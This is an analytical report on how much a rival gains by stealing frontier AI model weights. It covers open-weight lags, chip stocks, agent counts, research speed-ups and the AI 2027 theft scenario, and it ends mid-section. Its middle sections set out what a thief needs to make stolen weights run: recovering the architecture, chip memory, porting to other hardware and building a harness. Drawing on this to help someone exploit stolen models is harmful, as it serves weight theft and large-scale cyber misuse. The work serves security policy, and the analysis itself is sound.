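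AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It said its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly, because its researchers did not try to get the most out of them. Lyptus Research, an independent group, found a lag of 5.7 months on 291 offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder.

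The narrowing may not last. The frontier models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. On CAISI's version of the Chrome exploit test, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available credit and GLM-5.2 earned 21%. Epoch's October figure of a six-to-seven-month lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier from around the time of those jumps or earlier. If a thief had stolen Mythos Preview in April, open-weight models would have needed at least six months to match it, and may still not have done so.

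### How often the lead changes hands

The top model on the index changes much more often than Chinese developers catch up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 stayed at the top for a record length of time. But in the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, at least six new models took the top place between August 2025 and April 2026, or about one every six weeks. Gemini 3 Pro replaced GPT-5 in November, and GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead in December. GPT-5.3 Codex took it on 5 February, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April.

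Four of those six changes moved the lead from one company to another, and in the other two OpenAI overtook itself. Each new leader beat the last by only 0.7 to 3.5 points. The margin of error on each leader's score extends two to four points below it and about eight points above, so some of these changes may be noise. The companies just behind were also close. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, the frontier had passed its score only two months before.

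A stolen model stays the best in the world only until another American company releases a better one, but it can stay ahead of Chinese models for longer. If a Chinese company had stolen GPT-5 on its release day, it would have had a model as good as any in the world for 15 weeks, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. For more than eight months, until Kimi K2.6 appeared, the stolen model would also have been better than anything Chinese developers had published.

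### The falling cost of catching up

Rivals catch up partly because reproducing an existing capability takes less and less computing power. Developers find better training methods and data, and they know the goal is reachable. Epoch estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, took about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3 matched its performance six months later with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as many.

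If a cost falls by a factor f over t months, its halving time is t divided by the base-2 logarithm of f. For DeepSeek-V3 that is 6.2 / 3.0, or about two months, a rate that would cut the cost nearly 60-fold in a year. Halving times for other pairs of models are very different. The first three rows below use Epoch's estimates of training computation, and the last two use AISI's prices for cyber tasks that both models always solved.

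| Earlier model | Later model of equal or better ability | Fall in cost | Months between | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6-fold | 21 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | 8-fold | 6 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 86-fold | 7 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | 2.5-fold | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45-fold | 5 | 1 |

The range is wide partly because the starting points differ. By Epoch's estimate, Elon Musk's company xAI used more than seven times as much computation for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. A rival that matched Grok 4 cheaply therefore saved money partly because xAI had used more computation than it needed. The GPT-4 row is skewed in the other direction, because DeepSeek-V3 scored seven points above GPT-4. A model that only equalled GPT-4 would have cost less and could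 have come sooner.

The inputs are also uncertain. Epoch labels its figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 speculative. Its figures count the training run but not the experiments before it or the work done by any stronger model that the developer distilled. US agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models' outputs in training V3, which would make its saving look larger than its methods alone could achieve. Prices include profit margins, so a company that sells cheaply to win customers appears more efficient than it is. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek's model was between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive, depending on the task, so most of the 45-fold saving disappears in that comparison.

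The halving time also determines how far behind a rival with fewer chips should be. If the cost of a given capability halves every h months, a rival with one k-th of the leader's computing power can afford it after

h × log₂(k)

months. 80,000 Hours puts America's computing power at about 16 times China's, which is four halvings. The six-month halving time that follows from Toby Ord's figure gives a lag of two years. A halving time of two months gives eight months, close to what CAISI and Epoch measure. The 13-month estimate that 80,000 Hours cites implies a halving time of about three and a quarter months. The formula assumes that both sides are equally skilled and devote the same share of their chips to training, and neither assumption is safe. But it does show that a measured lag of six to nine months needs either very fast gains in efficiency or some other help, such as distillation.

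### Plausible lags by type of rival

The lag is harder to estimate for a thief outside the United States and China. The best-measured case is the French company Mistral. Its Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, reached a score that the American frontier had passed about eight months earlier, but the margin of error on that score is wide enough that the lag could be more than two years. Groups with no developer of their own must wait for an open-weight model equal to the stolen one, and they also need the hardware to run it. That requirement gets easier to meet with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

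The lags below run from the American model's public release, except where the table says otherwise.

| Rival | Plausible lag | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading American company | 0 to 2 months | Measured, from Epoch AI's scores for 2025 and 2026 |
| Chinese developer, general ability | 6 to 9 months | Measured by Epoch AI and CAISI; not yet settled for Kimi K3 |
| Chinese developer, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months | Measured by AISI and CAISI; may be longer for models from April 2026 onwards |
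| Chinese developer, if the theft comes three months before release | 9 to 12 months | Inferred by adding three months to the measured lag |
| Chinese developer without distillation | Up to 13 months | Inferred from computing power, as cited by 80,000 Hours |
| Mistral | About 8 months, possibly more than 24 | Measured once, on a model from 2025 |
| Criminal group or state with no frontier developer | 6 to 9 months, until an equal is free to download | Inferred from the Chinese lag, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese |

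## What must a rival have before stolen weights are useful?

Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that studied the theft of model weights, said in 2024 that a thief's remaining costs are small beside the cost of training. He gave the same figure as RAND's study, less than half a cent per thousand tokens. He was speaking about GPT-4-generation models, which mostly answered one question at a time. Newer models reason at length before they answer, and many work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Both changes have greatly increased the computing power a thief needs.

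Whatever the thief lacks can delay its first productive use of the model, which lengthens d, or limit how many copies it can run afterwards. In the earlier examples, set-up takes one month, which is a guess because no government has publicly described getting a stolen model to work.

### Getting the model to run

A thief without the architecture must work it out from the weights, and the difficulty depends partly on how the weights were saved. A commenter on Banerjee's post suggested that weights saved as an object of PyTorch, a common programming toolkit, may reveal some of the architecture, while a bare list of numbers is harder to interpret. A competent laboratory would probably need days or weeks to work out the architecture. A thief who copied the developer's code along with the weights could skip this step.

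The thief's chips must also hold the whole model in memory. An H200, the Nvidia chip that the US government approved for sale to China in January 2026, has 141 gigabytes. A model that fills three terabytes therefore needs at least 22 of them, or in practice three or four servers of eight chips each. Many organisations could buy that many, but splitting a model across servers slows it down because the chips must keep passing intermediate results to one another. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, struggle to serve Kimi K3 at all. The likely reason is the model's size of 2.8 trillion weights.

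Engineers may then have to adapt the model to different hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that Anthropic gets its computing power mainly from Google and Amazon, which design their own chips. China has none of those chips, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk. A Chinese thief would have to rewrite the program that runs the model so that it works on Nvidia or Huawei chips. The same weights would still work, but a hasty rewrite would run slowly, so the thief could serve fewer copies of the model until its engineers improved the program.

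Software can greatly change a chip's output. When Epoch AI tested Nvidia's newer GB300 chip on Kimi K3, it got only about half the output it had calculated, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The uncertainty is larger for Huawei's chips, and ChinaTalk calls the quality of the chips and their software an open question. Chinese developers already serve large open-weight models on the chips they have, so they could reuse much of that work for a stolen model. A government without such a developer would start with much less and would probably need more than a month.

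### The software around the model

An agent also depends on a harness, the software that passes instructions to the model, runs the tools it calls and selects which earlier steps to include in the model's input. The harness is separate from the weights, so a thief who takes only the weights must write their own.

The harness's choice of which earlier steps to show the model matters because long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, and an agent that loses an earlier finding may have to rediscover it. A weak harness could therefore leave the thief with a less capable agent than the developer's, even though both run the same weights. The gap would probably be largest in tasks that take hours, and small in writing a short program or answering a chemistry question.

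Writing a good harness adds to the set-up delay, but the thief's engineers could start with a simple one and tune it to the stolen model while using it. The thief might have copied the developer's harness along with the weights.

### Why running a model now costs more

Models have improved partly by using more computing power on each task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks covering science questions, competition mathematics and programming. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest market price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the best models used many more tokens even as the price per token fell. The range is rough because the trend is based on only five to seven record-setting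 models per benchmark. As an extreme case, they cite the roughly $3,000 per task that OpenAI spent running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. At Nevo's price, that sum would have bought 600 million tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of reaching any fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year. They attribute roughly a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, including the design and training of new models, and a further fall of about 30% a year to cheaper hardware. A rival using stolen weights gets little of that saving because it keeps running the same old model, so it gains from better hardware and serving software but not from more efficient models. If the rival is short of chips, it might switch to a cheaper model of its own before that model had fully caught up, because it could run more copies. It would then stop using the stolen model before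 month L.

How much computing power a thief needs to use stolen weights depends on where developers spend their extra inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) calculates that if developers scaled up inference instead of training, and each task took 100 times as much inference, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. But developers can also use inference during training, by having one model generate examples from which the next one learns. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 this way, using many runs of its predecessor o1. In that case the stolen weights already contain the benefit, and the thief doesn't need to repeat the inference. Developers of today's reasoning models do both, so the computing power a thief needs lies somewhere in between.

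OpenAI's use of computing power suggests that Nevo's comparison no longer holds at the leader's scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that the company used about half its computing power in 2025 for research and training and about half to serve its products. But those products had around a billion users, and a thief that wanted the model only for its own staff would need far less computing power to run it.

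### How much computing power each side has

Researchers compare stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip's peak speed into multiples of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million. China's share depends on which chips one counts:

| Chips counted as Chinese | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made by Huawei | About 1 million | Just over 5% |
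| The same, plus smuggled chips | About 1.7 million | 8% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | About 2.7 million | 13% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI, which combined sales estimates for each type of chip with company accounts and analysts' figures on who bought them. Smuggling is harder to count, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The last row adds ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented chips, which combines reports on particular data centres with a simulation. The author described this as the most uncertain part of the analysis. ChinaTalk's total, which includes several smaller Chinese chipmakers, is 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

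The American share is easier to establish. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies own more than 70% of the total, or about 14 times what Chinese companies own legally. A later Epoch study tracked the chips themselves through customs records, which was possible because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. *Chart of the Week*, from the investment publisher Banyan Hill, reports the study's finding that the United States received about 72% of the computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026 and China less than 10%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Counting rented chips as Chinese lowers the ratio to about five to one, the figure also used in *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

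80,000 Hours gives a ratio of 16 to one, which is higher than all of these. It uses the ratio to explain why it expects Chinese models to trail American ones by 13 months, so the ratio probably describes the computing power available for developing models. The ratios between five and 14 are more relevant to a thief that only wants to run a stolen model.

These ratios seem unlikely to shrink soon. The American share of new supply rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

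### How many agents can each side run?

Suppose, for example, that OpenAI is the leader and a Chinese rival runs its stolen model on 100,000 H200 chips. That number is plausible, since ChinaTalk cites a median estimate that 140,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which derives the figure from the electric power of the company's data centres.

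The number of agents per chip comes from a test by Artificial Analysis. It replays the recorded work of programming agents and counts how many a system can serve while each still gets its answers at a set speed. The requests average about 27,000 tokens, according to NVIDIA. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. The example also assumes that:

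- the stolen model needs as much computing power per agent as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model in the test;
- OpenAI uses half its computing power to run models, all of it on GB300s, each worth 2.5 H100-equivalents;
- both sides keep every chip busy with agents;
- the rival's software is as good as the software in the test.

| Who runs the model | Chips | Agents per chip | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
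| Leader | 340,000 GB300s | 57.5 | 19.6 million |
| Rival, on its own chips | 100,000 H200s | 1.4 | 140,000 |
| Rival, if the test underrates the H200 | 100,000 H200s | 7.2 | 720,000 |
| Rival, on chips rented abroad | 100,000 GB300s | 57.5 | 5.8 million |

The third row uses the eightfold lead that Epoch AI's index of inference performance gives the GB300 over the H200, instead of the 41-fold lead in the test. The test may be unfair to the H200, because Artificial Analysis configured those chips itself, without Nvidia's engineers, and thinks they may have more room to improve. A thief could run more agents by letting them work more slowly. Forkast gives about 91,500 agents per megawatt for GB300s when each agent needs only 20 tokens a second, about 50% more than Wccftech's 61,400.

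Renting chips makes the biggest difference to a rival's total computing power. US rules do not stop Chinese companies from renting top Nvidia chips in other countries, and distance is a small obstacle. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, to use about 300 rented servers. But a government that put stolen weights on someone else's machines would risk discovery, and the owner could cut off access.

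With a lag of 6.5 months and one month of set-up, the rival has 5.5 months to use the model. Its own chips would do 770,000 agent-months of work in that time. The leader's chips could do as much in just over a day, or in six days if the third row is right. OpenAI uses much of that capacity to serve customers, so the comparison overstates its advantage in a direct contest. The thief does far better in the scenario *AI 2027*, where its research goes at about half the leader's pace. If each agent needed 100 times as much computing power, as in Ord's example, the rival's own chips would run between 1,400 and 7,200 agents, and the leader's would run 196,000.

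### Uses that need few copies and uses that need many

Some uses need only a handful of servers. By the same figures, the four H200 servers that could hold a three-terabyte model would run between 45 and 230 agents. That is enough to search one organisation's software for flaws or to help a weapons laboratory with its simulations. A shortage of chips hardly matters for such work, so the rival's gain depends mainly on how long it takes to set up the model. Compute-heavy reasoning may even help small-scale misuse, because, as Ord notes, someone who cares about only a few tasks can use a lot of computing on each and get the necessary performance from a weaker model.

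*Scaling inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a different conclusion about terrorist groups. It predicts that they would lack the money or machines to get much output from an expensive model. Which view is right depends on the cost per task. A group with $1 million could pay for more than 300 tasks at $3,000 each, but only one at $1 million.

Reading a whole population's messages, attacking thousands of networks at the same time or offering the model to the public would take hundreds of thousands of copies. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours. If all of them used the stolen model every day, 140,000 agents could give each person about half a minute a day. A government that wanted to work on this scale would have to take chips from the companies that train its own models. Their executives say they are already short of chips, and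 giving any up would slow their attempt to match the stolen model.

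## Can a stolen model speed up the rival's own AI research?

A rival could also use the stolen model for AI research, having it write code, run experiments and suggest better ways of training. In the simple model of the gain, the theft does not change the pace of the rival's own research, so its value fades and the rival ends up where it would have been anyway. If the stolen model speeds up that research, the rival will be further along at the end of the window than it would have been without the theft, and it will keep what it learned after the stolen model is obsolete.

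The research speed-up is how many times faster AI research goes with a model's help than without it. A laboratory with a speed-up of 1.5 makes as much progress in two weeks as it would in three without AI.

### A first estimate

While the rival uses the stolen model, it works at the speed-up that model provides instead of the smaller one it gets from its own models. The extra progress is the difference between the two, multiplied by the window of use:

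permanent gain = (speed-up from the stolen model − speed-up from the rival's own) × (L − d)

The gain from a stolen model is measured in months of unassisted progress, meaning the progress the rival's researchers would make in a month with no AI help. With the earlier lag of 6.5 months and one month of set-up, the stolen model gives an advantage for 5.5 months. If the rival's own models speed up its research by a factor of 1.2 and the stolen one by a factor of 1.5, the gain is (1.5 − 1.2) × 5.5, or about 1.7 months. If the factors are 1.5 and 3, the gain is about eight months.

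The speed-up from a stolen model should be measured against what the rival's researchers can already do with other models, including released American models that they reach through intermediaries. A theft therefore helps their research most when the developer has kept the model for itself.

AI assistance also reduces the time a laboratory needs to do the same research. A laboratory working at three times its unassisted pace finishes work that would take eight months without AI in less than three months.

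### Corrections to the estimate

The estimate treats the difference between the two speed-ups as fixed, but the rival's own models improve during the window until they match the stolen one and the difference is zero. If the difference shrinks steadily, its average is half its starting value, so the gain is half the estimate.

AI models also improve through better algorithms and more computing power, but an AI research assistant speeds up only the work on algorithms. Forecasters often credit algorithms with about half of past progress. If that share holds, a laboratory that triples its pace on algorithms only doubles its overall pace, which again halves the gain from the theft.

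How much a model speeds up research also depends on how many chips its user has. A rival with fewer chips runs fewer copies of the model and tests fewer of the ideas they produce. Nobody knows how much this reduces the speed-up. Suppose the rival gets half of the extra speed the leader gets. A model that makes the leader's research 3 times as fast would then make the rival's 2 times as fast, and a model that makes the leader's 1.5 times as fast would make the rival's 1.25 times as fast. The speed-ups from the rival's own models stay the same, because they already reflect its chips.

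The table applies these corrections one after another, and the results are in months of unassisted progress.

| Estimate | Stolen model 1.5, own models 1.2 | Stolen model 3, own models 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Rival's own models catch up during the window | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Only algorithms speed up | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Rival gets half the extra speed | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Together the corrections cut the gain by more than 90%. Feedback adds to the gain, because faster research brings the rival's next model forward, and that model speeds up the research that follows. If the pace depended only on how good the models were, the rival would follow the same path as without the theft, but earlier. In the second row of the table, the rival with the stronger stolen model ends the window ahead by 4.1 months of unassisted progress while working at three times the unassisted pace, which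 puts it about six weeks ahead of its old path. If research later ran at 25 times the unassisted pace, those six weeks would contain nearly three years of unassisted progress. The head start would shrink if progress also depended on new chips and newly hired researchers, which the rival gets on the same dates with or without the theft.

The estimate also casts doubt on Banerjee's claim that a lagging country could leap ahead by stealing an unreleased model that makes research five times faster. The developer still has the same model, usually has more chips and is already working on a successor. At best, the theft lets the rival match the developer's pace. The rival could then pass other competitors, but it would pass the developer only if the developer slowed down for some other reason.

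### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most explicit account of such a theft is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month story, built on forecasts, about an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their speed-up figures, called progress multipliers, cover only algorithmic progress and include the time that experiments take as well as the time researchers spend thinking and coding.

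In the scenario AI 2027, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. If China stole it then, China could speed up its own research by nearly 50%. The Chinese company DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months, mainly because it is short of chips. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its research, and keeps the model for internal use. Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2's weights in February.

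DeepCent then has to run Agent-2 on a mix of chips that are not always easy to connect efficiently, and the variety makes its training code slow and prone to failure. Its engineers use the stolen model to fix this. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, Chinese data centres work nearly as efficiently as American ones "within a month or so". A stolen model that is good at programming may therefore reduce its own set-up time, which the simple model does not allow for.

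In the story, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain by August 2027. DeepCent's AI speeds up research tenfold, while OpenBrain's speeds it up 25-fold. The story attributes this difference mainly to computing power.

In August DeepCent's lag is still shorter than the six months that the simple model predicts, partly because its engineers keep training the stolen weights instead of going back to their own models. A spy also passes on algorithmic secrets until August, including the design of Agent-2's successor. Agent-2 gave OpenBrain only a threefold speed-up in January, so much of DeepCent's tenfold speed-up must come from the later training and the secrets. Beijing has also pooled almost all of China's AI chips for DeepCent, giving it half as much computing power as OpenBrain. The stolen weights, continued espionage and national mobilisation all shorten the lag, and the story does not separate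 their effects. Russia, which has no notable AI project in the story, steals algorithmic secrets but gets little use from them.

### Why two months can be a larger gap than six

The amount of research a lag represents depends on how fast the leader was working. In the six months before the fictional theft, OpenBrain's speed-up rises from at least 1.5 times to 3 times, so DeepCent's six-month lag equals between nine and 18 months of unassisted algorithmic progress. In the two months before August 2027, the speed-up rises from 10 times to 25 times, so a two-month lag equals between 20 and 50 months.

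Even if computing power accounts for half of all progress and keeps growing at its normal rate, DeepCent probably faces a larger difference in ability after the theft than before it, although its lag has shrunk by two thirds. The six-month lag before the theft is equivalent to between 7.5 and 12 months of overall progress without AI assistance, and the two-month lag after it to between 11 and 26.

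*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a companion paper to the scenario by one of its co-authors, gives this as the reason for American companies to tighten security in 2026. Dean expects a lead of about six months to matter more then than before, because a lead in research speed-up can compound.

A lead built this way could also end abruptly. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that faster research runs out of possible improvements sooner. If that would take five to ten years at the normal pace, it would take 18 to 37 days at 100 times that pace. The leader would then stall, and a rival a few months behind could catch up. On this view, the gap is widest in the middle of the acceleration.

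The story's dates have not held. In July 2025 its creators made their median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. They define this as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In November they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. In December they replaced a wrongly generated graph and noted that Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder had been 2030 once he allowed for factors outside the group's forecasting model. They had warned from the start that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

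These revisions affect when a theft would be valuable more than why it would be. The rival's gain still depends on how much a stolen model speeds up its research, and there is some evidence about that for existing models.

### How much AI speeds up research now

In surveys, people report large speed-ups from AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, said early-2026 AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about four times with Claude Mythos Preview, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Their caution has some basis, since a 2025 study found that AI tools had slowed programmers down.

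*AI 2027* gives a speed-up of 1.5 for early 2026, which is within the range in METR's survey. But METR asked people about their own work, whereas the scenario's figure covers the whole research process. The real speed-up of the whole process is probably lower than the survey suggests, because part of that process is waiting for experiments to finish.

Anthropic published the newest measurements in September 2026, in an index that rates each kind of research task from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without any human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task at level 4, where it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the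 work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The method leaves room for error because Claude was assessing its own contribution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It then used Claude to investigate how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude to assign the level. The ratings would still have to be very wrong to show a rise from 1% to 26% if there had been none.

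Anthropic's index measures how much of the work AI does, which is different from how much faster the work goes. A formula called Amdahl's law connects the two. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose the index's percentages are shares of working time. If Claude did its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it instead doubled the speed of 90% of the work, research would go 1.8 times as fast. To reach Agent-2's threefold speed-up, it would have to make that 90% nearly four times as fast. The slower parts of the work already limit Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

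Other evidence suggests that Claude is improving at research itself, though most of it also comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to a perfect score 15 months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite a harder comparison, also from Anthropic, in which Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers about what to do next 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

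The index also suggests how much computing power a thief would need for research. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The rival with 100,000 H200 chips in the earlier example could run 140,000 agents, so 30,000 would take about a fifth of its chips. A Chinese developer could probably run that many agents on a stolen model.

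Matching Anthropic's experiments would be harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 25% of its computing power for experiments and 6% to run its AI researchers. The stolen model could suggest and write experiments for the rival, but each one would still need chips.

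### What a theft would gain today

Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to convert a gap in test scores into a research speed-up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI has made researchers four times as productive since then, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. The calculation is rough, partly because the staff who reported the fourfold speed-up were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

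The same method can be used to estimate the effect of a theft. In the earlier example, the stolen model is 6.6 points better than the rival's own best model when the window opens, and its lead falls by 1.2 points a month. At 9% a point, it would make the rival's researchers about 1.8 times as productive at first, and this boost would shrink to nothing by the end of the window. In total, the rival would permanently gain 1.9 months of its normal algorithmic progress.

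The table repeats this calculation for other speed-ups. It assumes that research speeds up in proportion to researchers' productivity and that the rival's chip supply does not limit its progress, so the gains are more likely too high than too low.

| Evidence for the speed-up | Gain in productivity per index point | Boost when the window opens | Permanent gain in algorithms (months) | Permanent gain overall (months) |
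|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey, low end (1.4 times) | 2% | 1.15 times | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| METR survey, high end (2 times) | 4% | 1.3 times | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic staff (4 times) | 9% | 1.8 times | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Level at which progress would speed itself up | 15% | 2.8 times | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Based on the evidence in the first three rows, stealing a frontier model today would permanently advance the rival's progress by between a week and a month. The rival in the example lags by 6.5 months, so it would still lose most of its gain from the theft once its own models caught up with the stolen one. Stealing a model before its release would gain the rival more, as it does in the simple model.

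### Whether the gain grows or shrinks afterwards

The last row of the table comes from a question that Cunningham and colleagues ask about the whole field. They want to know when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on a loop with three links:

- Better algorithms produce better models. Doubling algorithmic efficiency, which means needing half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability, adds about 4.5 points to the index.
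- Better models make researchers more productive, by some percentage for each point.
- More research produces better algorithms. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency.

A 1% improvement in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must raise research productivity by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. The estimate is 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself.

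This threshold also determines whether a thief's gain shrinks or grows after the window closes. Below it, AI's help with research doesn't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. A rival pushed ahead by a theft then progresses slightly more slowly than it would have from its old position, so its "permanent" gain would erode over the following months or years. Above the threshold, the gain would grow with time. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, in a self-sustaining acceleration, even companies with small differences in technical skill could end up far apart in ability.

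*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a quantity modelled on epidemiology's reproduction number. Each improvement leads to more improvement in the next generation of models if this number is above one, and the effect dies away if it is below one. A developer can cross this threshold before its progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast without crossing it. A government deciding whether to steal a model therefore could not tell from the speed of progress alone whether the gain from stealing it would grow.

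The 9% estimate may already be too low. It is an average over the whole period since February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure is rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), where two of its authors work, calls the calculation "very loose" and adds that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

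Sceptics expect friction to limit how much AI can speed up its own development. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert predicts that models will become central to AI development but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste. Another objection is that researchers must test new algorithms by experiment, so a shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress as well as training. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, gives the usual reply in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently.

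*AI 2027* itself allows for a strong version of this limit. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. The answer matters more to a thief than to the leader. If good ideas can replace experiments, stolen weights would help a rival make up for its shortage of chips. If they cannot, the rival would soon have more ideas than it could test, and its speed-up would be well below the leader's.

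The loop could also be stronger in some kinds of work than in others. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to become very good at tasks with quick, clear checks, such as making code run faster, before it becomes good at messier work. AI progress could then accelerate on research benchmarks without much effect on the economy. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until a part it cannot improve limits further progress. A rival that stole a model early in such a spurt could train models noticeably more efficiently than it would have without the theft, but it might still be no better at designing weapons or running an economy.

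## Which uses keep their value after better models appear?

Sella Nevo said in a 2024 interview that whether stolen weights lose their value when the next generation of models arrives depends on the use. In economic competition between countries, he thought, a better model makes the stolen one less valuable, although the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. He worried more about misuse. If a model can help someone do something terrible, he said, he does not much care that its developer has a better one a few months later.

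Nevo's estimate of "years" looks too long for a Chinese developer, since Chinese companies have needed seven to nine months to match recent American models. The estimate better fits a country with no frontier developer, provided that nobody publishes an equally good model in the meantime.

### Capability thresholds

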